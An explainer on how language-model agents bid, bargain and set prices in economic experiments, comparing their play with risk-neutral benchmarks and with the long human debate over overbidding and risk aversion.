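# Risk behavior of language-model agents in auctions, bargaining and simulated markets

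## Agents, auctions and risk attitudes: the terms used

In economic experiments, a language-model agent is a language model that receives a game's rules and history as text and returns a bid, an offer or a price. Economists have run laboratory auctions and markets with paid human subjects for decades, and for many of these games they have exact predictions of how a player who cares only about average profit would behave. Researchers now replace the human subjects with language models and compare their play with the same predictions. The models often depart from the predictions, and some of the departures look like caution about risk but may have another cause. An agent may bid low because it avoids risk or because it has misunderstood the payment rule, and the two problems need different remedies.

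### How a language model becomes a bidder

The set-up of Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, a paper they revised in September 2026, is a good specimen. Their program writes a separate message, the prompt, for each bidder. In paraphrase, with an illustrative value filled in, a prompt for one of their auctions runs:

> You are Bidder Andy and you face two other bidders. Each bidder's value for the prize is a random amount from $0 to $49, with all amounts equally likely. Everyone privately submits one bid, in steps of 10 cents. The highest bidder gets the prize and pays the second-highest bid. If you win, you earn your value minus that price. If you lose, you earn nothing. Your value is $26. Your main goal is to choose the bid with the highest expected profit. Explain your plan in 100 words or fewer, then give your bid as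 a number.

The model replies in two labelled parts, a plan and an action. A program extracts the number from the action part with a fixed text-matching rule, finds the winner and calculates everyone's profit. Each bidder is a separate call to the model, so no bidder sees another's plan. In the main experiments, each auction has new values and no record of earlier rounds.

Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different bids. Experimenters control this randomness with a number called the temperature. Shah and colleagues set it to 0.5 for the models that accept the setting. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) used 0.7 in a pricing experiment because its four agents played identically with the randomness switched off.

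An answer also counts only if the program can read it. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from August 2025, never completed the step-by-step auctions in the study by Shah and colleagues. It wrote out the optimal strategy instead, so the study has no bids from it in those auctions.

### Money, risk and wealth

Predicting a bid requires an assumption about what the bidder wants. Theorists usually assume quasilinear utility, in which a winner's payoff is the item's value minus the price, v − p, and a loser's payoff is zero. *Competitive Equilibria for Non-quasilinear Bidders in Combinatorial Auctions* (2016) describes this as the default way to capture the value of unspent money, which the bidder can spend elsewhere. Under quasilinear utility, a bidder who values a lamp at $30 will pay up to $30 for it whether she has $100 in the bank or $1 million.

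A coin toss can illustrate the three risk attitudes. Heads pays $10 and tails pays nothing, so the toss is worth $5 on average. A risk-neutral player ranks gambles by their average payoff alone, so she is indifferent between the toss and a sure $5. A risk-averse player prefers the sure $5 and would accept somewhat less instead of the toss. Her certainty equivalent is the sure sum she finds exactly as good as the toss. If it is $4, she gives up $1 of average payoff to avoid the risk. A risk-seeking player's certainty equivalent is above $5, for example $6. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) uses this toss to give agents a risk attitude. Its prompt describes a player who would pay $4, $5 or $6 for the toss.

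Economists often compress the attitude into one number, the risk-aversion coefficient r, through the utility function u(x) = x^(1−r), where x is the money gained and r is below 1. The certainty equivalent c of the toss then solves

c^(1−r) = ½ · 10^(1−r), which gives c = 10 · (½)^(1/(1−r)).

With r = 0, the formula gives a certainty equivalent of $5, which is risk neutrality. A certainty equivalent of $4 corresponds to an r of about 0.24, and r = 0.5 gives $2.50. The risk-seeking player at $6 has an r of about −0.36. Strictly, a buying price differs from a certainty equivalent, because a buyer who pays $4 and sees tails loses $4. The conversion treats the $4 as a sum taken in place of the toss. The meaning of r also varies between papers. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019), a risk-averse bidder also has an r between 0 and 1, but a smaller r means more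 aversion.

Risk aversion of this kind does not change how much a bidder values the lamp. If her utility is a concave function of her net gain, u(v − p), she will still pay up to $30 for a lamp she is certain to get, because any lower price leaves her with a gain. The concavity affects her choices only when the outcome is uncertain. Wealth and budgets, however, change what a buyer will pay even when nothing is uncertain, which violates quasilinearity.

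*A Dynamic Programming Model for Determining Bidding Strategies in Sequential Auctions* (2013) gives a formula for how a buyer's gain from a purchase depends on her wealth. If she holds m dollars and pays p, her gain is v + f(m − p) − f(m), where v is the item's utility and f is her utility from money. If f is the square root and v is 1, a buyer with $100 will pay at most $19 for the item, and a buyer with $400 will pay up to $39. If f is a straight line, m drops out and the formula reduces to the quasilinear case. According to the paper, quasilinearity is a reasonable assumption when the payment is small enough to have little effect on the buyer's other purchases.

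The square root would also make this buyer dislike gambles, which is one reason people confuse risk aversion with non-quasilinear preferences. *Price of Anarchy for Mechanisms with Risk-Averse Agents* (2018) points out that players with budget limits lack quasilinear preferences even when they are risk-neutral. To put numbers on a case from *Selling to Non-linear Agents* (2020), suppose one buyer values an item at $100 but has only $20, and another values it at $50 and has plenty of money. For the item outright, the first can offer only $20, while the second will offer $50. For a one-in-ten chance of the item, the first will pay $10 and the second only $5. Someone who saw only the outright offers might call the first buyer timid, but she is risk-neutral.

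Most one-shot auction prompts give a language-model agent no bank balance or budget, so wealth effects are unlikely there. They can appear when the agent has cash to manage, as in simulated asset markets. Fitting an r to the agent's choices then also requires deciding how much wealth to include in the formula. This decision matters because the optimal bid can depend on wealth. In one set of calculated bids in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, the optimal bid falls as the bidder's wealth rises, and for very risk-averse bidders it can exceed that wealth.

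### The games

In a **first-price auction**, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Bidding one's full value guarantees zero profit, so bidders shade, meaning they bid below their value. Shading more increases the profit from winning but lowers the chance of winning, so risk-averse bidders shade less.

A **second-price auction** differs only in that the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid therefore affects whether they win but not what they pay if they do. This makes bidding exactly one's value a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the rivals do. Zhu and colleagues note that this holds for any bidder with a private value who prefers more money to less, whether cautious or not.

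An **ascending clock auction** reaches the same result in small steps. The price climbs from zero, and at each step bidders either stay or leave for good. The last bidder remaining wins and pays the price at which the previous bidder dropped out. Bidders learn when a rival leaves in the open version but not in the closed one.

Most of these experiments use private values, meaning that each bidder knows what the item is worth to them and learning what the others know would not change that value. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a noisy estimate of its value. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate tends to be too high, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

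In **alternating-offer bargaining**, a buyer and a seller take turns naming a price until one accepts or the talks end. If the item is worth $80 to the buyer and costs the seller $50, the surplus is $30, and the price determines how they split it. A concession is a move from one's own last offer toward the other side's. Holding out for a better price risks ending with no deal.

In **repeated price setting**, two or more sellers set prices in the same market for many rounds. In the prompted-agent part of *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, set prices in pairs. Each copy was prompted to pursue long-run profit, saw its own price, its rival's price, its sales and its profit for the last 30 rounds, and chose one of 33 prices. A price is supracompetitive if it is above the equilibrium price of the same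 game played once. In tacit collusion, sellers sustain such prices without any agreement or message because of how each expects its rivals to respond.

The risk-neutral benchmark is the bid, offer or price that theory predicts for risk-neutral players with quasilinear utility. A bidder overbids when it bids above the benchmark for the auction format. In a first-price auction, the benchmark is below the bidder's value, so a bidder can overbid and still make money on every win.

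### Induced values and the profit instruction

Experimenters cannot directly observe how much a subject values a good. In *Experimental economics*, the economist Vernon Smith (1976) set out the standard solution, the theory of induced values, which grew out of seminars at Purdue University in the 1960s. The experimenter sells an abstract token and promises to pay a fixed sum to whoever holds it at the end. If a subject is promised $26 for the token, it is worth $26 to that subject in the experiment, and buying it for $20 earns them $6.

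This requires only that people prefer more money to less. Smith (1980) gave the algebra in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*. A buyer who can redeem q units for R(q) dollars and pays p for each chooses q to maximize U[R(q) − pq], where U is the unknown utility of money. At the best q, U′ · [R′(q) − p] = 0. Since U′ is positive, it cancels, leaving R′(q) = p, so the buyer stops where the next unit redeems for its price, whatever the shape of U.

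That cancellation holds only when the price is known and the purchase is certain. In a first-price auction, the bidder does not know whether a given bid will win, so the shape of U affects the choice of bid. Induced values therefore fix what the item is worth to a human subject but not the subject's attitude to risk, which is why researchers can use laboratory auctions to study risk aversion in people.

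Unlike human subjects, language-model agents are not paid. Shah and colleagues, who model their design on Smith's, assign each agent a value and then tell it that its top priority is a bid that "maximizes your expected profit". Instructions for human subjects encourage them to earn as much as they can, which leaves room for caution. Maximizing expected profit is a narrower goal because it requires risk neutrality, which means ranking choices by their expected money payoff. An agent with that instruction that takes a sure $4 instead of the coin toss has not followed the prompt. "Long-run profit", the goal in many pricing prompts, is less strict but also favors risk neutrality, because luck tends to average out over many rounds.

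Smith thought it could be useful to tell experimental subjects to act as if make-believe profits were real, but he expected the results to depend more on the particular experimenter, the subject group and the complexity of the task. He also warned that subjects find thinking burdensome and may care about what others earn. His warning about make-believe profits applies fully to language-model agents, since all their profits are make-believe. A saved dollar has no use to an agent unless the prompt specifies one. *Competitive Equilibria for Non-quasilinear Bidders in Combinatorial Auctions* describes an event planner in a similar position, who has a fixed budget for drinks, cannot keep what she saves, and may see next year's budget cut if she spends too little.

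### Preference, error or instruction

Suppose an agent has a value of $30 and must choose from a menu that lists each bid's chance of winning.

| Bid | Chance of winning | Profit if it wins | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 40% | $15 | $6.00 |
| $20 | 70% | $10 | $7.00 |
| $25 | 90% | $5 | $4.50 |

The prompt asks for the highest expected profit, so the right answer is $20. The agent bids $25.

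An agent that chooses the $25 may have a **preference** for safety. With the utility function above, a player whose r is greater than about 0.64 would make that choice, and an agent could carry such an attitude from its training into the game despite the instruction. It may instead have made an **error**, such as misreading the rules, multiplying wrongly, or working out the right answer and then writing down another. Or it may not have followed the **instruction**, because it lost track of the stated goal or gave more weight to something else in the prompt, such as a description of itself as a careful buyer. An economist who saw only this one choice could not tell which explanation was right, and could fit a plausible r to it in all three cases.

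More evidence can help distinguish a real risk preference from other causes. A real preference should carry over between tasks, so an r measured on lotteries should predict bids in a first-price auction. It should not affect bids in a second-price auction with private values, where caution gives no reason to bid above or below one's value. A consistent gap between bids and values there suggests error or an effect of the prompt. If rewording the same game changes the bids, the wording is at least part of the cause.

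Errors are easier to identify in tasks with stated probabilities, because a program can compute the best choice exactly. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) gave small reasoning models menus of the kind shown above and found that most of the profit loss occurred after the value of the best option had already appeared in the text. It tested separately for errors made by the experimenters' program in reading the models' answers.

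A choice can be called an error only relative to an agreed goal. Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) therefore limited *STEER*, their test of economic rationality, to questions with a well-defined right answer, including questions about maximizing expected utility. Where theory leaves the answer open, they proposed asking the model directly for the behavior they wanted. But if the prompt names a risk attitude, the test measures how well the model follows it, not the attitude the model would have had without the prompt. Zhu and colleagues similarly caution that their coin-toss prompts changed how agents bid, but that such changes alone do not identify why the agents had missed the benchmark before.

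## What risk-neutral and risk-averse players should do

The effect of risk aversion on play depends on the game. A risk-averse player should bid more than a risk-neutral one in a first-price auction, the same in a second-price auction with private values, and less in a third-price auction. In bargaining, she usually settles for less. The table compares a risk-neutral player with one whose r is 0.5, who values a coin toss for $10 or nothing at $2.50.

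| Game | Quantity | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction, three bidders | Bid as a share of value | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Second-price auction | Bid as a share of value | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Splitting $1 with a risk-neutral player | Share received | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| One final offer to a buyer worth $0 to $1 | Price asked | $0.50 | $0.33 |
| The same offer | Chance of a sale | 0.50 | 0.67 |
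| Repeated pricing, two sellers | Lowest discount factor that sustains a high price | 0.50 | 0.29 |

### First-price auctions

Suppose n bidders draw their values independently, with every amount from zero to some maximum equally likely, and each rival bids a fixed fraction of value. The chance that a bid of b beats one rival is then proportional to b, and the chance that it beats all n − 1 rivals is proportional to b^(n−1). A bidder with value v and utility u(x) = x^(1−r) chooses b to maximize

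b^(n−1) · (v − b)^(1−r).

A slightly higher bid raises the first factor at the proportional rate (n−1)/b and lowers the second at the rate (1−r)/(v−b). At the best bid these rates are equal, which gives

b = (n−1)v / (n−r).

The formula does not depend on the fraction that the rivals use, so it gives the best reply whatever that fraction is, provided the resulting bid does not exceed the highest bid a rival could make. If everyone follows the formula, no one gains by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

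In an auction with three bidders whose values lie between $0 and $49, a bidder with a value of $30 bids $20 if she is risk-neutral (r = 0) and $24 if she is risk-averse with r = 0.5. Against two risk-neutral rivals, the higher bid raises her chance of winning from 37% to 54% but cuts her profit on a win from $10 to $6. Her expected profit falls by about 14%, from $3.75 to $3.24.

The result does not depend on the power function or on evenly spread values. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *On Risk Aversion in Auctions*, proved that when bidders know their values and share one utility function, making that function more concave never lowers the equilibrium bids. If losing pays nothing and u(0) = 0, their condition for the bid function β is

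β′(v) = Λ(v) · u(x)/u′(x), where x = v − β(v).

Here Λ depends only on how values are distributed. It measures the proportional rate at which a bidder's chance of winning rises as she bids like someone with a slightly higher value. The ratio u(x)/u′(x) measures how much profit on a win the bidder would give up for a better chance of winning. It equals x for a risk-neutral bidder and x/(1−r) for the power function. A higher bid works like insurance because it reduces the bidder's profit in the best outcomes, wins at a low price, and makes the worst outcome, losing, less likely.

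The argument that risk-averse players should bid higher assumes that winning never causes a loss. In a common-value auction, the item may turn out to be worth less than the bid. A higher bid then also raises the chance of winning at a loss, so a risk-averse player may no longer prefer it.

Risk aversion raises bids less when there are more bidders. With ten bidders, r = 0.5 raises the bid only from 0.90 to 0.95 of value. Estimates of r also become more sensitive to small bidding errors. Solving the formula for r gives r = n − (n−1)v/b, so if a risk-neutral bidder bids too high by 1% of her value, the fitted r is 0.04 with three bidders and 0.11 with ten.

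A firm that wants only profit may still have reason to use an agent that is not risk-neutral. *Equilibrium Analysis in Markets with Asymmetric Utility Functions* (Bichler, Ewert and Ockenfels, 2025) computes equilibria for two bidders with values between 0 and 100. When one bidder was risk-neutral and the other was risk-averse (r = 0.2), the risk-averse bidder earned 16.0 on average and the risk-neutral one 15.4. Two risk-neutral bidders would have earned 16.6 each. In the paper's model of firms that meet repeatedly and choose their agents' risk parameters, both firms choose risk-seeking agents in equilibrium, and these agents bid below the one-shot benchmark. Low bids in a repeated first-price auction can therefore be a sensible choice by the firms rather than an error.

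### Second-price, third-price and all-pay auctions

In a second-price auction, let v be a bidder's value for the item and p the highest rival bid. Bidding above v changes the outcome only when p lies between v and her bid, and then she wins the item but pays p − v more than it is worth to her. Bidding below v changes the outcome only when p lies between her bid and v, and then she misses a gain of v − p. Bidding v is therefore at least as good as any other bid for every possible p, so it is optimal under any utility function that increases with net gain.

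Pease and Whitmeyer showed that greater risk aversion lowers second-price bids when a bidder does not know what the item is worth to her. In equilibrium, she bids the price at which she is indifferent between winning and losing. Winning is a gamble on the item's value, so a more risk-averse bidder needs a lower price to accept it over the safe outcome of losing.

The power function does not work for losses, so economists often replace it with u(x) = 1 − e^(−Ax), where a larger A means more risk aversion. Under this function, a player's caution does not change with wealth, which is called constant absolute risk aversion. With A = 0.1 per dollar, the coin toss for $10 or nothing is worth $3.80 to the player. Suppose an item in a second-price auction is equally likely to be worth $20 or $40, and rivals' bids carry no information about which. A risk-neutral bidder bids $30, and a bidder with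 A = 0.1 bids $25.66.

In a third-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. No one uses this format outside the laboratory. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, analyzed it because it separates risk aversion from a general tendency to bid high. When one of n bidders has value v and ties with her strongest rival, the price is the bid of the next rival down, whose value averages v(n−2)/(n−1) if values are evenly spread. A risk-neutral bidder is willing to win this tie if the price averages v or less. If everyone bids the same fixed multiple of value, that multiple must be (n−1)/(n−2), so bids exceed values.

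Winning the tie is a gamble with an average gain of zero. A risk-averse bidder would refuse it, so equilibrium bids must be lower. With constant absolute risk aversion, Kagel and Levin derived

b = v + (1/A) · ln[1 + Av/(n−2)].

For a value of $20 and five bidders, the risk-neutral bid is $26.67 and the bid at A = 0.1 is $25.11. With ten bidders, the bids are $22.50 and $22.23.

All-pay auctions charge every bidder, including the losers, and economists use them as models of lobbying and research races. Fibich, Gavious and Sela (2006), in *All-pay auctions with risk-averse players*, found that caution lowers bids at low values and raises them at high ones. A player with a low value will probably lose and pay for nothing, so she cuts her bid. A player with a high value has more to fear from losing the item. In their example with two players, values evenly spread from 0 to 1 and utility x −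 εx², the bid is approximately

v²/2 + ε(v⁴/2 − v³/3).

The second term is negative for values below two-thirds and positive above. With ε = 0.25, a player with a value of 1 bids about 0.54 instead of 0.50.

### Bargaining

John Nash's bargaining solution predicts the agreement that maximizes the product of the two players' utility gains over having no deal. Suppose they divide $1, one player has utility x^(1−r), and the other is risk-neutral. If the first receives x, the product is

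x^(1−r) · (1 − x).

Suppose two players are splitting a dollar and get nothing if they disagree. The first has utility x^(1−r) for a share x, where r measures risk aversion, and the second is risk-neutral. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their utilities, x^(1−r)(1−x), which is largest when (1−r)/x = 1/(1−x). The first player therefore receives (1−r)/(2−r), which is half the dollar when r = 0 and a third when r = 0.5. If a seller's cost is $50 and the buyer's value is $80, a buyer with r = 0.5 facing a risk-neutral seller would pay $70, instead of the $65 a risk-neutral buyer would pay.

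Nash's solution is a formula and does not model offers or refusals. *Risk Aversion and the Relationship between Nash's Solution and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* (Roth, 1989) compares the solution's predictions about risk attitudes with those of a game in which the players alternate offers with no fixed end. In such games, risk aversion matters if a refusal might end the talks, because the player who fears that outcome more will accept a worse offer.

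Suppose a seller with zero cost makes one final offer to a buyer whose value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. The seller's utility from receiving a price p is p^(1−r), where a higher r means more risk aversion. The buyer accepts with probability 1 − p, so the seller maximizes p^(1−r) · (1 − p) by asking (1−r)/(2−r). A risk-neutral seller (r = 0) asks $0.50 and sells half the time, while a risk-averse seller with r = 0.5 asks about $0.33 and sells two-thirds of the time.

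Pricing cautiously lowers the seller's expected revenue from 25 cents to 22 cents, but she and the buyer together realize 89% of the possible gains from trade, up from 75% at the risk-neutral price. The cautious seller would therefore look like a better bargainer than a risk-neutral one if judged by completed deals, but a worse one if judged by profit.

Risk aversion can also improve a player's terms. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers agreements that might leave a player worse off than no deal. The other side must then compensate a risk-averse player for taking the risk.

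The usual claim that risk aversion weakens a bargainer is safe only when the deal's outcome is certain. For example, suppose a client values a job at $24, and a contractor who accepts it has an equal chance of gaining or losing a further $20. Nash's bargaining solution gives a risk-neutral contractor a fee of $12. A risk-averse contractor with A = 0.1 receives about $18, because she would refuse any fee below $13.25.

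### Repeated pricing

Two sellers can both charge a high price and earn C each per round. A seller who undercuts earns D in that round. Her rival then responds by charging the competitive price forever, which leaves her with N per round. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight she gives to the next round relative to the current one. Keeping the high price is worth u(C)/(1−δ), and undercutting is worth u(D) + δu(N)/(1−δ). The high price survives if

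δ ≥ [u(D) − u(C)] / [u(D) − u(N)].

Suppose the undercutter takes the whole market for one round, so D = 1, C = 0.5 and N = 0. With r = 0, the threshold is 0.50. With r = 0.5, u(C) is about 0.71 and the threshold falls to 0.29. A seller with concave utility is therefore easier to keep in a collusive arrangement, because doubling her profit for one round less than doubles her utility.

In this calculation, however, the seller knows exactly how her rival will respond, so the curvature of u reflects a dislike of uneven income from round to round, not of risk. The formula also assumes that she sees every undercut, that the game has no known last round, and that she values each round's profit separately and cannot save it. If she knows what will happen and cares only about her discounted total profit, maximizing any increasing function of that total is the same as maximizing the total, so the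 threshold returns to 0.50 for every r.

Risk aversion can even raise the continuation chance a seller needs before she prefers the high price. Let δ be the chance that the game continues for another round, and suppose the seller's utility is the square root of her total undiscounted profit. Undercutting at once earns her 1 for certain, while keeping the high price earns her 0.5 per round for an uncertain number of rounds. She prefers the high price in the first round only if δ is at least about 0.55.

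Doubt about the rival also makes a risk-averse seller less willing to set a high price. Suppose a low price guarantees a profit of 0.3, and a high price earns 0.5 if the rival matches it and nothing otherwise. A risk-neutral seller needs a 60% chance of a match to choose the high price, while a seller with r = 0.5 needs 77%. Many prompts set long-run profit as the pricing agent's goal. Because long-run profit is a total, the 0.29 threshold alone does not justify attributing an agent's high prices to risk aversion.

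### What curved utility does to auction design

Truthful bidding is optimal in a second-price auction whatever the player's attitude to risk, because it does at least as well as any other bid whatever the highest rival bid is. The same holds for the wider family of mechanisms where a player's report affects what she receives, but her payment for any given outcome depends only on the others' reports.

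Risk aversion breaks revenue equivalence, the theorem that the standard auction formats raise the same average revenue when bidders are risk-neutral and have independent private values. With three risk-neutral bidders and values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, first-price and second-price auctions both average 0.50. If every bidder has a risk-aversion coefficient r of 0.5, the first-price average rises to 0.60 and the second-price average stays at 0.50. With n bidders who share the same r, the first-price auction raises n/(n−r) times as much as the second-price auction.

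When bidders are risk-averse, a third-price auction raises less revenue than a first-price or second-price auction, according to Kagel and Levin. In a two-player all-pay example from Fibich and colleagues, slight risk aversion raises revenue when bidders' values are evenly spread and lowers it when high values are much more common than low ones.

A seller can earn more without making the bidders worse off. Fibich and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Steven Matthews that bidders with constant absolute risk aversion are indifferent between first-price and second-price auctions. These bidders pay more on average in the first-price auction but face less risk about the price.

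*Asymptotic Analysis of Large Auctions with Risk-Averse Bidders* (Fibich and Gavious, 2008) showed that the revenue difference between first-price, second-price and similar auctions shrinks in proportion to 1/n² as the number of bidders n grows. This happens because a winner's profit is small when there are many rivals, and a smooth utility curve is nearly straight over small amounts. The power utility function is infinitely steep at zero gain, so with that function the difference shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. The paper also proved that some other auction mechanisms keep a revenue gap however many bidders take part.

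An auction is efficient if the item goes to whoever values it most. A first-price auction can be inefficient when bidders differ in caution. For example, with three bidders, a cautious one with r = 0.5 and a value of $25 bids $20, and a risk-neutral one with a value of $29 bids $19.33, so the item goes to the bidder who values it less.

Curved utility also upsets the expected-externality mechanism, which theorists designed to reach efficient decisions without money from outside the group. Two players with values between 0 and 1 each report a value for an item, and the higher report gets it. Each player also receives a payment from the other, equal to the average benefit that her report leaves to him. If she reports t, he gets the item whenever his value exceeds t, which is worth (1−t²)/2 to him on average. Assuming that he reports truthfully, her expected payoff is

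vt − t²/2 + 1/6,

which is largest at t = v. A risk-neutral player therefore tells the truth. A player with utility x − x²/2 and a value of 0.50 does best by reporting about 0.53. She exaggerates for the same reason that she would overbid in a first-price auction, accepting a smaller payment in return for a better chance of the item.

Budget limits can make an auction inefficient even when all bidders are risk-neutral. In a second-price auction, a buyer who values the item at $100 but has only $20 can do no better than bid $20. A rival who values it at $50 and has enough cash will outbid her, so the item goes to the buyer who values it less.

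With wealth effects, a buyer of several items may have no fixed values to report. The earlier buyer with $100 and square-root utility from money will pay up to $19 for one item. Suppose a second item would give her as much utility as the first. She will pay up to $19 for the second if she got the first free, but only $17 if she paid $19 for the first, because she then has $81 left.

Wealth also changes the bid that a given r implies in a first-price auction. Consider a bidder with a value of $30 and a single rival whose bids are evenly spread over the relevant range. If she applies the square root to her gain alone, she bids $20. If she applies it to her gain plus $100 of existing wealth, she bids about $15.25, close to the risk-neutral $15. Human subjects have wealth outside the laboratory, so a large r in a low-stakes auction is already hard to reconcile with ordinary utility of wealth.

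### The dispute over human overbidding

People in laboratory first-price auctions usually bid above the risk-neutral benchmark, and economists have argued since the 1980s about whether risk aversion is the reason. *Theory and Individual Behavior of First-Price Auctions* (Cox, Smith and Walker, 1988) made the leading case that it is. Its model lets each bidder have a different degree of risk aversion. The results of 47 experiments generally supported this model, but not the simpler one-parameter version common in the theoretical literature. The richer model's fit still had an anomaly, because too many of the straight lines fitted to individual subjects' bids implied a nonzero bid for an item worth nothing.

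Three years earlier, in *Experimental Development of Sealed-Bid Auction Theory*, the same economists had reported experiments with a payment method meant to make bidders act as if they were risk-neutral. Instead of money, subjects earned chances to win a fixed prize in a final lottery. A player who maximizes expected utility should value each extra chance equally and so bid at the risk-neutral benchmark, but the subjects still bid above it.

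Cox and colleagues concluded that the payment method had failed, while critics took the result as evidence against risk aversion. Later work gives some support for doubting the method. *A pure variation of risk in private-value auctions* (Kirchkamp, Reiss and Sadrieh, 2008) cites experiments in which subjects' choices were even further from risk-neutral with lottery payments than with cash.

Kagel and Levin's third-price auction is a sharper test, since risk aversion should lower bids there. They paid business and economics students at the University of Houston, who had values between $0 and $28.30 and competed in groups of about five or ten. In the first-price auctions, 78% of bids were above the benchmark in groups of about five and 61% in groups of about ten. In the third-price auctions, 61% of bids were below the benchmark in groups of about five, as risk aversion predicts, but 60% were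 above it in groups of about ten.

Kagel and Levin's second-price auctions suggest a reason for the mixed result. In the smaller groups, 67% of bids exceeded the bidder's value, which is a mistake at any level of risk aversion. Subjects had little chance to learn this because even winners lost money only about a quarter of the time. The same overbidding could have raised third-price bids. But after Kagel and Levin subtracted the average second-price overbid from the third-price bids, 51% of those in the larger groups were still above the benchmark.

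They concluded that subjects probably combined some real risk aversion with errors. Their formula makes this plausible. At a value of $20 and A = 0.1, risk aversion lowers the third-price bid by $1.56 with five bidders but by only $0.27 with ten, so a small upward error is enough to hide the effect with ten. Experience also mattered. Among subjects new to auctions, 60% of third-price bids in the smaller groups were above the benchmark, compared with 28% in a session of subjects who had taken part in private-value auctions before.

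Other explanations predict the same first-price bids as risk aversion. Suppose a bidder is risk-neutral about money but treats a winning chance of p as if it were p^g, with g above 1, so she underweights every uncertain chance. She maximizes p^g · (v − b), which has the same solution as maximizing p · (v − b)^(1/g). Her bids are therefore the same as those of a risk-averse bidder with r = 1 − 1/g. For example, g = 2 gives the same bids as r = 0.5.

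Regret can also make a bidder look risk-averse. Suppose that when a bidder loses to a price below her value, she feels regret equal to a times the profit she could have made. If values are uniformly distributed, she bids like a bidder with r = a/(1+a), whatever the number of rivals. If she minds missing a dollar as much as she enjoys earning one, a is 1 and she again looks like a bidder with r = 0.5. Researchers cannot tell these three explanations apart using only first-price bids from a standard experiment.

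*Separating probability weighting and risk aversion in first-price auctions* (Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker, 2022) describes a way to distinguish risk aversion from a common form of probability weighting, in which people overrate small chances and underrate large ones. The 208 online subjects had values between 226 and 500 and bid against a computer that drew its bid at random between 100 and a known ceiling. The ceiling was 300 in one auction and 400 or 500 in another. A risk-neutral bidder never bids above 300, so she bids the same in both auctions.

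A sufficiently risk-averse bidder with a high value bids above 300 under the high ceiling but exactly 300 under the low one, where 300 guarantees a win. Probability weighting of this form instead leads to a lower bid under the high ceiling for some values. When each subject was allowed up to two exceptions in six pairs of bids, 43 subjects fitted risk aversion and 65 fitted probability weighting, with 21 fitting both. Another 19 did not change their bids, and 102 fitted none of these patterns. Subjects' caution in a separate lottery task did not significantly predict which pattern their bids followed, although a general risk preference should carry over between tasks.

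Bids that look risk-averse may also come from a simple habit. When values are evenly spread, a bidder who always takes a fixed percentage off her value produces the same straight line as the risk-aversion formula. Chen and Plott (1998), in *Nonlinear Behavior in Sealed Bid First Price Auctions*, point out that earlier experiments could not clearly distinguish the two for individual bidders. Kirchkamp and colleagues report that, when values were unevenly spread, Chen and Plott found that a simple markdown rule predicted bids better than constant relative risk aversion.

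Overbidding also costs bidders little, so the economist Glenn Harrison objected to reading much into it. Cox, Smith and Walker published a reply in 1992. In the earlier example of a bidder with a $30 value and two risk-neutral rivals, bidding $22 instead of $20 costs her only 12 cents of expected profit, so careless play could easily produce bids that far from the benchmark. But carelessness alone does not explain why the errors are mostly upward. Bidding $18 costs her 10 cents, so if less costly errors are more common, she should underbid slightly more often than she overbids.

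Kirchkamp and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how much risk matters, because they changed the risk and left the bidders' preferences alone. In each of 12 rounds, pairs of subjects in Magdeburg, Germany, stated what they would bid at six values from 50 to 100. A computer used these bids to play 50 auctions with new random values. Some subjects earned the profit from one randomly chosen auction, and others earned the profit from all 50. Good and bad luck largely cancel over 50 auctions, so even a very risk-averse bidder who is paid for all of them should bid close to the benchmark.

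Paying for all 50 auctions removed about 40% of the first-price overbidding. At a value of 100, where the benchmark is 75, the average bid fell from 88.5 to 83.0. The same change had no significant effect in second-price auctions, where risk should not matter. An earlier version of the study, *A pure variation of risk in first-price auctions* (2008), included a group that was paid the profit from ten auctions. In the later rounds, its average bid at a value of 100 was 82.2, compared with 82.0 for the group paid for all 50, so paying for ten auctions was enough to produce most of the effect.

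The remaining 60% of the overbidding needs another explanation. Lower risk also worsened underbidding at a value of 50, where the average bid fell from 46.1 to 43.8 against a benchmark of 50. Fitting the standard formula to the bids at a value of 100 without accounting for the payment rule would give an estimated r of 0.70 for the subjects paid for one auction and 0.48 for those paid for 50. The second estimate is mostly spurious, because a bidder with an r of 0.48 who earns the profit from 50 auctions should bid close to 75.

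## One-shot auctions: bids compared with the risk-neutral benchmark

Many language-model agents overbid in first-price auctions, as people do, and in both cases the reason is in question. Most of the evidence on agents comes from two versions of one study. In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 models overbid, and interpreted this as consistent with risk aversion. Their September 2026 revision covers five models and drops that interpretation. It reports the size and direction of the deviations and how the auction formats rank against each other. Dropping the interpretation was justified, because in other formats the agents made errors that no attitude to risk can explain.

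### How the two versions differ

The 2025 experiments by Shah and colleagues followed the procedure of a human laboratory session. In each session, three agents bid against each other for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a plan, learned its value (from $0 to $99), bid in whole dollars, saw all the bids and the winner's profit, and wrote a short reflection to carry into the next round. Five sessions for each sealed-bid format gave 225 bids per format. The whole project included more than 1,000 auctions and cost less than $400.

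This design is a poor test of risk attitudes in a single auction. The prompt set long-run profit as the goal and told the agents to try many strategies, including "possibly risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes". An agent that followed this advice would sometimes place a bid it expected to lose money on to see how the others reacted. One agent planned to bid 65% of its value and add occasional random bids so that rivals could not predict it. Prompt wording can also greatly affect bids in repeated first-price auctions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), pairs of agents bid about their full value under one prompt and often well below it under another.

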